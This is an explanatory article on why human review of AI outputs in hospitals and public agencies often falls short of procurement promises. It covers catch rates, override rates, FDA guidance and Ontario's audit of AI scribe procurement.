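# Why human oversight of AI differs in practice from what buyers were promised, and what procurement can do about it

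## What buyers are promised and how it goes wrong

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person checks what an AI system produces and can correct it. Hospitals, councils and government departments often buy AI systems on the understanding that this check will happen. They expect, for example, that a radiologist will look at the scan that the software has read, or that a caseworker will consider its recommendation on a benefit claim before anyone acts on it. This matters because the systems make mistakes, and buyers need to know who will catch them. After installation, staff may rush the check, find ways round it, or lack the time and information to do it.

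Three parties have a stake in the promise. The seller supplies the system and describes how people should use it. The procurement panel writes the buyer's requirements, scores the bids and chooses one. The reviewer, such as a doctor, nurse or caseworker, is expected to check the output. Most reviewers in a large organisation have no part in the sale, if only because there are too many of them. Some panels include clinicians. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* that radiologists and radiographers sat on the panels when England's National Health Service (NHS) bought AI for chest imaging. Each panel, however, was choosing for every hospital in its regional network.

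According to the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), hospital leaders may not know how to judge a product's claims, and clinicians may get minimal explanation or training when they start using a new tool. Clinicians therefore have to keep promises that were mostly made to other people.

Ambient digital scribes, a popular product, record a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue that the appeal of these scribes rests on two assumptions: that software can cleanly take over the documentation work, and that the clinician's review of the draft keeps any remaining risk under control. But review takes some of the time the scribe is meant to save, so the hospital has a reason to want it kept short. Preston and colleagues warn that this pressure may lead to superficial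 checking, though their article is a viewpoint based on earlier research and does not measure how much checking suffers. *Real-World Data Needs Real-World Doctors* (2026) describes a similar tension beyond scribes. Sellers market AI as a cost-cutting answer to staff shortages, while alerting and triage systems frequently create new work for clinicians.

### The basic terms

An oversight design specifies who checks an AI system's output, when they check it, what information they have and what power they have to change it. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of software that assesses prostate MRI scans and passes each assessment to a radiologist, who confirms, modifies or rejects it.

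Hospitals and clinics keep patient records and place orders, such as a prescription for penicillin, in software called an electronic health record. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings, scores or recommendations about a particular patient. If the patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, for example, the software might show the doctor a warning, called an alert. The doctor overrides the alert by rejecting it and continuing with the order, perhaps after learning that the "allergy" was an upset stomach twenty years ago.

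That override was probably right. The override rate, the share of alerts or recommendations that reviewers reject, includes both right and wrong overrides, so it doesn't show how often reviewers were right to override.

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's attention to warnings when they receive too many, or too many useless ones. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from AHRQ's patient safety site, PSNet, describes a teenager in hospital who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering doctor to ignore the alerts. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present. Many studies use a high override rate as a proxy for fatigue, but doctors also override alerts that are irrelevant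 or badly designed. Ray and colleagues would instead look for a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which a hospital can detect only if it has measured that baseline.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a doctor might sign an AI-drafted note with the wrong dose even though the medication chart, open on the same screen, gives the right one. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the software didn't warn of it, from commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice.

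### Three ideas from implementation science

Implementation science studies what happens to interventions such as treatments, checklists and software in routine use. Buyers may learn very little about actual use from formal adoption alone. A national audit cited in *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) found that 75% of Norwegian hospitals had adopted telehealth in principle, yet fewer than 1% of outpatient consultations in the participating specialties took place that way in 2013.

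Fidelity is the degree to which people carry out an intervention as its designers intended. Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, measure it as adherence to the planned content, coverage, frequency and duration. For a rule that a radiologist must check every AI reading of a chest X-ray, content is whether the radiologist examines the image or only glances at the software's summary. Coverage is whether every reading gets a check, including those made overnight. Frequency and duration are whether checks happen as often, and take as long, as planned.

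Staff can fall far short of what a programme requires even when it is officially running. Carroll and colleagues cite a residential treatment programme for adolescents in which staff spent only about half the required time on the prescribed activities. In another study they cite, family doctors reported following clear, detailed recommendations almost twice as often as vague ones. Clinicians are probably less likely to follow an oversight design that consists only of the words "a clinician will review the output" than one that gives clear, detailed instructions.

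Measuring fidelity also helps a buyer interpret a bad result. Suppose two hospitals let the same number of AI errors through. Reviewers at the first did everything the design required, so that hospital needs a different design. The second hospital doesn't yet know whether its design works, because its reviewers had stopped opening the images.

The second idea is the difference between work as imagined and work as done. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) defines work as imagined as what should happen under normal working conditions, and work as done as what actually happens as conditions change. According to the white paper, clinicians adjust their work because patients, staffing and equipment vary, not because they are careless, and these adjustments are why care usually goes right. An emergency department that made its staff read and apply all fifty-odd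 pages of a guideline for every patient with a headache would have almost no time left for treatment.

Anderson, Ross and colleagues (2016) argue in *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model* that work departs from plans because real demand never quite matches the demand managers expected when they planned staff, equipment and procedures. The people on shift make up the difference with shortcuts and workarounds. Anderson and colleagues think some gap will always remain. Their paper is the plan for a study in two departments of a London hospital, so this is the theory they set out to apply, not a finding.

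Someone measuring fidelity counts a departure from the plan as a loss, but in the view of Hollnagel and colleagues, the same departure may have kept the patient safe. Carroll and colleagues describe a middle position, in which the essential components stay fixed and staff can adapt the rest. For the X-ray check, it might be essential that the radiologist sees the original image and can change the result, while local staff could choose the room and the hour. It is hard to know which components are essential, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that staff need to follow the whole design where nobody knows.

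The third idea is the NASSS framework, which Greenhalgh and colleagues built to explain why health technologies so often fail after a promising start. The letters stand for non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. Each of the framework's seven domains prompts a question about a review step.

| Domain | What it covers | Applied to a review step |
|---|---|---|
| Condition or illness | How well understood and predictable the health problem is | Are cases clear enough for a reviewer to recognise a wrong output? |
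| Technology | Its features, dependability and supply, and the knowledge and support users need | Can the reviewer see what the output rests on? |
| Value proposition | Its worth to the developer, and to patients and the buyer | Do the savings survive once review time counts as a cost? |
| Adopters | What it demands of staff, patients and carers | Do reviewers have the skills, and do they accept the role? |
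| Organisation | Capacity, readiness, funding, routines and the work of implementation | Who sets the review up, and from what budget? |
| Wider context | Policy, regulation, professional bodies and public attitudes | Who answers for an error that the reviewer missed? |
| Embedding and adaptation over time | Room to adjust the technology and the service, and the organisation's resilience | Can the review change when the software or the workload does? |

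In their framework, Greenhalgh and colleagues rate the challenges in each domain as simple, complicated or complex. They followed six technology programmes in more than 20 British organisations for up to three years, and found that programmes with complexity in several domains rarely, if ever, became part of mainstream care. Forecasts of use and savings were typically too optimistic, and several organisations did not realise they needed to budget for implementation as well as the technology. Most of the programmes involved technologies such as video consultations and pendant alarms, and none tested people checking AI, so the framework is better for identifying problems than for estimating how likely they are. Greenhalgh and colleagues intend it to guide conversations and warn against using it as a checklist.

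### Three ways the gap opens

Buyers may not get the human check they were promised because nobody tested whether it works. A seller can measure the software's accuracy without measuring how reviewers handle its mistakes. AHRQ points out that the human-in-the-loop model relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. With an AI scribe, the draft may arrive only after the consultation, so the doctor has to check it against memory, perhaps after seeing several similar patients. Missing symptoms may be harder to notice than invented ones because nothing on the page shows that they were left out. An experiment in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) suggests that physicians may also struggle to spot malfunctions in diagnostic AI. In such cases, staff can do exactly what the design requires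 and still miss the error.

Installation can also change a design that would have worked. Suppose the panel approved a design in which the radiologist forms a view of the scan before opening the AI reading. If the hospital's image viewer displays the software's marks from the start, the radiologist loses that independent first look, though nobody decided to drop it. Login settings can also change how the design works in practice. Ramsay and colleagues found that at one NHS site in the chest imaging programme, it was hard to ensure that only trained staff used the AI because the diagnostic system did not set access for individual users.

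Daily work can also make the check less effective. Preston and colleagues expect review to become more cursory as clinicians find draft after draft "good enough". AHRQ calls this automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, and notes that it is especially likely with highly reliable systems. Management can add to the problem. In the model Anderson and colleagues propose, a run of good outcomes may reduce capacity if it persuades people that the unit needs fewer staff. When reviewers find few errors, they appear to have spare time, whether there were few errors to find or they had stopped finding them.

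Each route calls for action at a different point: before the contract, between the contract and go-live (the moment a system starts to affect real work), or in the months after. The reviewer's formal responsibility may stay the same throughout. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (2026) names the position of a reviewer who remains responsible without the knowledge, time or authority to verify the output. The study draws on public Reddit threads, so it helps describe the problem but cannot show how common it is.

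### Rejecting good warnings, accepting bad outputs

Much of the hospital evidence is about alerts, while many buyers now want to know about draft notes and scan readings. Alert fatigue makes people reject good warnings, whereas automation bias makes them accept bad outputs. An alert checks a decision the doctor has already made, whereas a draft note is the software's work and the doctor has to check it. A doctor in a hurry will take the quickest way to finish, which is to dismiss the alert and sign the note. A high override rate for drug alerts therefore can't be used to predict how many faulty notes the same doctors would correct.

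Research on automation outside medicine supports keeping the two apart. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), starts from the finding that operators often under-use automated aids and also over-rely on them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) adds that a system's false alarms and its misses affect people differently. It also cites evidence that people may keep relying on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even where they would do better to ignore it.

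PSNet's advice on alert fatigue includes removing inconsequential alerts, so that the remaining ones deserve attention. But this may worsen the problem of inattention, because people monitor more dependable systems less closely.

The contrast has exceptions. In the simulated prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues, medical students obeyed false alerts in about 64% of the scenarios that contained them, leaving out a medicine that was safe. They had been told the system was highly accurate and had seen too few alerts to grow tired of them. A single product can also produce both failures on one ward, if nurses dismiss its frequent sepsis warnings but assume a patient is well when it gives no warning. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, accordingly sets staff the aim of "neither reflexively dismissing the AI nor blindly accepting its outputs".

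### Why the evidence comes mostly from hospitals

Most of the evidence on oversight in routine use comes from health care, partly because electronic health records can log each alert and what the clinician did next. Few other workplaces give researchers such a record. Because errors can injure people, hospitals also have patient safety staff, incident reports and a related research literature. The laboratory work has a different origin. Lyell and colleagues note that most research on automation bias came from human factors studies of aviation and process control.

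Oversight in other sectors may be easier than in hospitals in some respects and harder in others. Hollnagel and colleagues observe that airlines can cancel a flight in bad weather, whereas a hospital often cannot put off treatment. PSNet contrasts the clutter of hospital warnings with cockpits, where designers restrict warnings to highly consequential ones. In a benefits office, a caseworker may be able to hold a doubtful claim until the next day, which ought to make careful review easier. But a wrongly refused claimant may not appeal, and the office may then never learn that its reviewer missed an error. The effects of time pressure and repetition probably carry over to such an office, but it should not use a hospital's override rate, or the share of errors its doctors catch, in place of its own measurements.

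## Stating what the reviewer must catch

The promise that "a clinician reviews every output" is almost impossible to break. A doctor who opens each draft for three seconds and signs it has kept the promise, whether or not anyone found a mistake. The scoping review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* points out that a signature documents a checkpoint but does not show that the reviewer had the information, time and competence to do anything useful there. To find out whether oversight works, a buyer needs to start with a claim that could turn out to be false.

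*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* lists some of what an institution should specify: who reviews, when, with what information and authority, and how they document the review. The buyer also has to state which errors the reviewer must catch, what share of them, and how long the reviewer gets.

Consider an invented hospital that buys a tool to draft 200 discharge summaries a day. A discharge summary tells the patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. Suppose 5% of the drafts, or ten a day, contain an important error. The hospital's claim might look like this:

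| Part of the claim | For the discharge summaries |
|---|---|
| Errors to catch | A wrong or missing diagnosis, medicine, dose, allergy or follow-up plan |
| Reviewer | A doctor who treated the patient during this stay |
| Information on screen | The draft, next to the medication chart and the notes it draws on |
| Time allowed | A fixed number of minutes per draft, set after timing real reviews |
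| Power to change the output | The doctor can correct, discard or hold back the draft without asking anyone |
| Required catch rate | 90% of the listed errors corrected before the summary goes out |

The share of errors reviewers must catch depends on how many the hospital will tolerate. If it expects ten errors a day and can accept one getting through, reviewers must catch the other nine, or 90%. The hospital can then write that figure into the contract as a threshold.

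### Choosing the errors and the reviewer

The list of errors needs care because some kinds are harder to find. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

Omissions are also a likely problem with discharge summaries. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, asked clinicians to rate 292 summaries that OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. Twenty of them (6.8%) scored two or lower out of five for completeness, most often because they lacked the clinical course or the management plan. The raters reported no invented content. Both raters distrusted nine summaries (3.1%).

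These results make the invented 5% believable, but they are not error rates. The raters did not have the full patient record, so they could easily have missed a wrong dose that looked plausible. GPT-4o is an old model, and a buyer needs figures for the tool it is considering. The Dutch hospital requires clinicians to review and edit the drafts in live use, but the study did not measure how many errors they catch.

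The hospital must also decide what makes an error important. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) describes an audit that found omissions in six of 50 drafts. When six physicians wrote notes by hand for those six cases, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item as the draft, so many of the omissions probably mattered little. If a hospital counts every such omission as an error, its reviewers will look worse than they are.

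The same audit found one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One error is far too few to establish a catch rate, but it suggests that the claim should specify the reviewer's experience as well as their profession.

Naming two reviewers can be worse than naming one, because responsibility can become diffuse between them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting who oversees an AI system and how. Applying the template to a hiring system exposed this risk between the two people formally assigned to oversee it.

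To decide how much time to allow for review, a hospital can start from published timings and then measure its own. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small simulated trial by Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), eye doctors took between six and seven minutes to review and edit each AI-drafted discharge summary. Blinded experts generally rated the edited documents above the unedited drafts.

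### Four conditions for a working check

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out four conditions for effective review in "Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop", a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, a summary from the programme behind the work, reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to dispute that output and the practical ability to intervene. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, calls these conditions epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

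In the invented hospital, a doctor who understands the system knows that the tool tends to leave out management plans, and checks for one. Time means enough minutes to compare the draft with the chart. Authority is easy to confuse with practical ability. A junior doctor may be able to edit the summary but lack the authority to change a diagnosis without a consultant's permission. A consultant may have that authority but be unable to intervene because the software has already sent the summary.

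Whether a reviewer meets the conditions depends on the task. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* builds on the four conditions by comparing one reviewer's information, time and authority with what one particular check requires. A pharmacist with three minutes might be able to check a list of medicines but not to judge whether a baby is feeding well enough to go home, because the nurses and parents have that knowledge. The study treats a single shortfall as enough to undermine the check if it stops the reviewer from detecting or correcting a problem.

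*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes an earlier set of requirements: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The last two shift the emphasis to the reviewer's own state and aims. A doctor at the end of a night shift may have the record, the time and the authority, but mainly want to clear the queue.

Even a willing reviewer with the right information can miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others misread evidence of it. The study did not involve doctors reading summaries, but the result gives buyers good reason to ask separately how often reviewers notice errors.

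### How ten errors become six

The invented hospital catches an error only if four things go right, one after another. The table shows what happens to the ten faulty drafts on an average day.

| Step | Chance, given the steps before it | Errors still on course to be caught |
|---|---|---|
| The tool makes an important error | – | 10 |
| The doctor reads the draft | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| The source record is visible | 0.9 | 7.2 |
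| The doctor notices the error | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| The doctor corrects it in time | 0.95 | 4.1 |

Three of the four chances would look good in a sales presentation, but multiplied together the four give a catch rate of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.41, or 41%. Doctors correct about four errors a day. About six a day get through, or more than 2,000 a year.

Each chance is conditional. The 0.6 is the share of errors that doctors notice once they are reading the draft with the record in view, so the hospital can't replace it with a figure for all drafts. The chances also have to describe faulty drafts in particular. If doctors skip the longest summaries, and the tool makes most of its mistakes in long summaries, a log showing that doctors read 80% of all drafts would overstate the share of faulty ones they read.

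The calculation is slightly pessimistic in assuming that nobody can catch an error without the source record. A doctor who remembers the patient well might catch a few.

Working through the steps helps the hospital decide what to fix. If doctors read every draft, the catch rate would rise only to 51%. If they noticed 90% of errors instead of 60%, it would rise to 62%. Four equally reliable steps would each have to succeed about 97% of the time to reach the required 90%.

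The 41% is an illustration, and real reviewers may do much better. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But garbled words may be easier to spot than a fluent sentence that is false.

Stating the AI's and the reviewer's chances separately is also useful outside hospitals. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system for US food benefits in which AI flags possible payment errors and a person corrects them. The simulation starts with an 80% chance that the AI flags a detectable error and an 80% chance that the reviewer corrects a real error once flagged. When reviewers checked only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with the reviewer's chance lowered to 60%, and 21 reached it with that chance raised to 100%. Under these assumptions, changing the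 AI's chance to 60% or 100% instead gave the same two results.

The buyer may have to guess some of the chances at first. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to assess AI agents before deployment, treats the success rate of human review as either measured or explicitly assumed. A buyer can likewise mark each number as measured or assumed, and replace the assumptions with measurements as results come in.

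### Why an override rate says little about oversight

Sellers and hospitals can usually report an override rate, because software can log it. Suppose two reviewers at the invented hospital each handle a day's 200 drafts, and each rejects 20 by discarding them or correcting their clinical content. Both have an override rate of 10%, but one carefully compares drafts with the record, while the other rejects drafts more or less at random.

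| | Draft has an important error (10) | Draft is sound (190) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects it | Caught: careful 9, careless 1 | Wrongly rejected: careful 11, careless 19 |
| Reviewer accepts it | Missed: careful 1, careless 9 | Rightly accepted: careful 179, careless 171 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches. It is 90% for the careful reviewer and 10% for the careless one. The wrong-rejection rate is the share of good outputs that a reviewer rejects. It is about 6% for the careful reviewer and 10% for the careless one.

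The override rate mixes the two. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the wrong-rejection rate, then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

With *e* at 5%, a reviewer who catches every error overrides only 5% of drafts for that reason. If the override rate is 10%, at least half of the overrides must therefore be of sound drafts, and the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

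*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, which does not show whether they were right to agree. The review distinguishes over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Most of the studies used lay participants, so their results are a poor guide to how many errors a doctor would catch, but the distinction applies to doctors too.

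Counting edits doesn't show how carefully someone reviewed a draft. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports editing data for 960 AI-drafted clinic notes. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians. A physician who changed very little might be careless, or might have had excellent drafts.

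*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 encounters and found that clinicians corrected facts, but also added specialist detail, changed patients' expressions into medical terms and condensed the text. A doctor can therefore rewrite half a summary for style and still miss a wrong dose.

Logs can be wrong even about what the reviewer decided. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a 2022 study of medication alerts, found many cases in which a physician appeared to follow an alert and then prescribed the same drug again. The study counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. It also assessed whether each alert was appropriate for the patient, which a log alone could not have shown.

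An override rate has one good use. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI-built software, points out that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. If the invented hospital expects ten faulty drafts a day and its doctors reject none all week, it already knows that something is wrong. But to find the catch rate, it also has to find out how many errors the doctors missed. It can do this, for example, with a seeded-error test, in which it plants known errors among the drafts.

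The hospital needs the wrong-rejection rate as well because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every draft, leaving doctors to write all 200 summaries themselves. Wrong rejections can also harm patients if a doctor changes a correct dose. *READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The hospital could therefore expand its claim to require that reviewers catch at least 90% of the listed errors and wrongly reject no more than 5% of sound drafts. That limit would still allow nine unnecessary rejections a day.

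## Checking sellers' claims and scoring bids

In the US, sellers of clinical software have a legal reason to promise a human reviewer. Software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients can be federally regulated as a medical device. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some of this software, partly on the condition that clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves.

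The promise of human oversight is useful to sellers in any country because buyers worry that the software will make mistakes. A seller can admit that it does and add that a doctor will correct them.

### The US exemption for software that clinicians can check

Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Finally, the seller must intend the software to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and not rely primarily on the software.

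A product must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so having a human reviewer isn't enough by itself. A tool that reads chest X-rays is a device no matter how carefully a radiologist checks its readings.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, explains how it interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It recommends that sellers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, how it works, what data its developers relied on and how it performed in validation studies. The software should also show what is missing from the patient's information. If it recommends an antibiotic, for example, the doctor should be able to see which symptoms and past prescriptions it used, and that a relevant test result is missing. These recommendations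 are not binding, and sellers can meet the criterion in other ways.

The criterion concerns what the seller intends the software to make possible. It doesn't require anyone to show that doctors at a particular hospital review the basis of its recommendations. An exempt tool would probably still be exempt if a hospital gave its doctors 20 seconds for each recommendation.

The FDA considers a clinician's time only when a decision is critical and time-sensitive. It regulates software for these decisions as a device because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation. A tool that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours is therefore regulated, while one that predicts a patient's future risk may not be. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, also lists sepsis and stroke alerts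 as devices. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations, and cites a single 2004 conference paper as support. A doctor clearing a backlog of routine recommendations may have just as little time, but the FDA bases its test on the kind of decision and does not consider workload.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026 and reissued it on January 29. The law firm Covington compares the January 6 version with the 2022 guidance in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In 2022, the FDA expected exempt software to offer clinicians a list of options. It now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't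 define "clinically appropriate".

One of the FDA's examples is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a professional then reviews, revises and finalises. The software would be a device if it analysed the image itself. Several other examples also mention a professional who reviews the output, so the change gives sellers another reason to promise human review. It may also make that review harder, because a doctor who sees only one recommendation can't compare it with alternatives on screen.

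The FDA's other changes matter less. It moved its exclusion of time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, with little practical effect. It also put more emphasis on showing clinicians the most relevant information first, so that they aren't overloaded. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't directly addressed products such as medical chatbots for clinicians, and that its view of many documentation tools remains unclear.

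A US buyer should therefore ask whether the product is a regulated device. If the seller says it is exempt, the buyer can ask for everything the FDA recommends under the fourth criterion. A seller that cannot produce it has a weak basis for claiming that doctors can check the tool's recommendations.

### How Ontario chose its AI scribes

In May 2026, the Ontario government relied on the same promise to defend its purchase of AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, had set up a list of approved vendors in April 2025. Doctors, nurse practitioners and other health professionals can buy a scribe from the list but don't have to. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how 20 vendors got onto the list.

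Supply Ontario chose them in two stages, consulting the health ministry and two health organisations, Ontario Health and OntarioMD. In the first stage, vendors declared that their products met the mandatory requirements, such as security controls and the ability to generate comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators scored the vendors out of 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total (rounded) | Average for approved vendors |
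|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| System security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business, such as training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls on bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

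A vendor needed 371 points, or 70%, to get onto the list. No criterion had its own minimum, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy, security and bias and still collect up to 407 points from the rest.

To judge accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals then compared the resulting notes with what the doctor and patient had said. They found errors in the notes from all 20 approved vendors:

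- Twelve vendors' notes named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Nine vendors' notes contained inventions, such as a referral for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Some notes included the statement "no masses found", although the recordings contained no discussion of masses.
- Seventeen vendors' notes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations, and six did so in both.

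Two consultations per vendor are too few to estimate how often any one scribe makes such errors, and the products have probably changed since. But when 17 of 20 products miss the same kind of information, a buyer has good reason to add that omission to the list of errors that reviewers must catch.

The test may even have made the scribes look better than they are. Vendors processed the recordings on their own premises and sent in the notes with a signed statement that they hadn't edited the notes. Supply Ontario did not ask for a live demonstration. The auditor points out that a vendor could have run a recording several times or altered the result, but doesn't allege that any vendor cheated.

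OntarioMD told doctors to review the notes manually, but Supply Ontario did not require the scribes to include a sign-off for doctors to confirm they had done so. Without one, a clinic may not even know which notes its doctors say they have checked.

### The replies from the minister and Supply Ontario

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, answered that "doctors make any final decisions", according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). He also said that the errors had come up in testing, not in real use, and that scribes save doctors about five hours a week. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, replied that the tools were in use. In CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, Spence says that her doctor at a recent appointment was using a scribe, and that she asked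 the doctor to check the transcript.

Crawford was right about where the evaluators saw the errors. But the vendors whose products made those errors went onto the approved list, so the government was relying on doctors to catch similar ones in practice. The auditor examined the purchase but did not measure how many errors doctors catch, and Crawford cited no measurement either. The time savings don't show that doctors catch the errors, since a doctor can save more time by checking less.

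Supply Ontario accepted most of the auditor's recommendations. It agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases and to require the results of bias tests. It said it would "consider" live demonstrations and would work with vendors to find out whether a mandatory sign-off is feasible. But it refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria together gave them enough.

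That defence would be reasonable if somebody had verified the mandatory requirements, since a strict pass-or-fail test can protect patients better than a few extra points. But vendors passed the first stage simply by stating that they met the requirements. The Auditor General of Ontario also found that 11 of the 20 approved vendors had submitted no independent security report or certification. Bidders could promise to send documents later. Yet Supply Ontario states on its public page for the list, *Tender-20123*, that vendors had to provide at least one recognised security certification.

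A clinic that reads that page would probably assume somebody had checked. Two family doctors who use scribes make a similar complaint in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*. They think the agency's reliance on vendors' own reports matters more than the errors in the notes, because physicians had been assured that approved scribes met provincial requirements.

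Canada has since run a larger scribe programme with closer checks. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a national advisory group took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations before Canada Health Infoway offered funded licences to up to 10,000 primary care clinicians. More than 10,000 registered within two weeks, so the demonstrations don't seem to have discouraged uptake. About 90% of clinicians rated the tool as valuable in an independent evaluation, but that rating doesn't show whether they catch its mistakes.

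### How weights can pick the worse tool

Suppose the invented hospital from the previous section receives two bids for its discharge summary tool. Bid A comes from a local firm whose tool writes drafts with many errors. Bid B comes from a firm with a small local office, and its tool's drafts are much more accurate. The bids are otherwise equally good. The table gives each bid's marks out of 100 and two possible sets of weights. The first set groups Ontario's criteria under four headings.

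| Criterion | Bid A | Bid B | Ontario's weights | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local presence | 90 | 40 | 30% | 5% |
| Privacy, security and bias controls | 75 | 75 | 42% | 35% |
| Contract, format and business | 80 | 80 | 24% | 20% |
| Accuracy of the drafts | 40 | 90 | 4% | 40% |
| **Bid A's total** | | | **79** | **63** |
| **Bid B's total** | | | **66** | **80** |

The hospital multiplies each mark by its weight and adds the results to get each bid's total. With Ontario's weights, Bid A wins by 13 points. Bid B falls below the 70% pass mark, so the hospital couldn't buy the more accurate tool. With the alternative weights, Bid B wins by 17 points and Bid A fails.

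Under the first set of weights, Bid A would beat Bid B by 78 to 67 even if all of Bid B's drafts were perfect and all of Bid A's were useless. Raising accuracy from zero to 100 adds only four points, and a bidder can gain the same four by raising its mark for local presence from 40 to 54.

A panel can find this kind of problem before it publishes the tender by inventing a bid that no clinician would accept and scoring it. If that bid wins, the panel needs to change the weights or add a minimum. With a minimum of 80 for accuracy, the hospital would reject Bid A under either set of weights.

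Minimums also let a public body pursue other aims. A province may reasonably want to support local companies, for example, and could give them extra points once they show their products are accurate enough. The hospital would still have to decide what the accuracy mark measures. Even weighting accuracy at 40% won't help if evaluators award the mark for a well-written description of quality control.

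### Claims that did not survive inspection

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sold hospitals generative AI that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement and said an investigation had found that the company's accuracy figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that when it advertises such figures, it will explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or have an independent auditor assess them.

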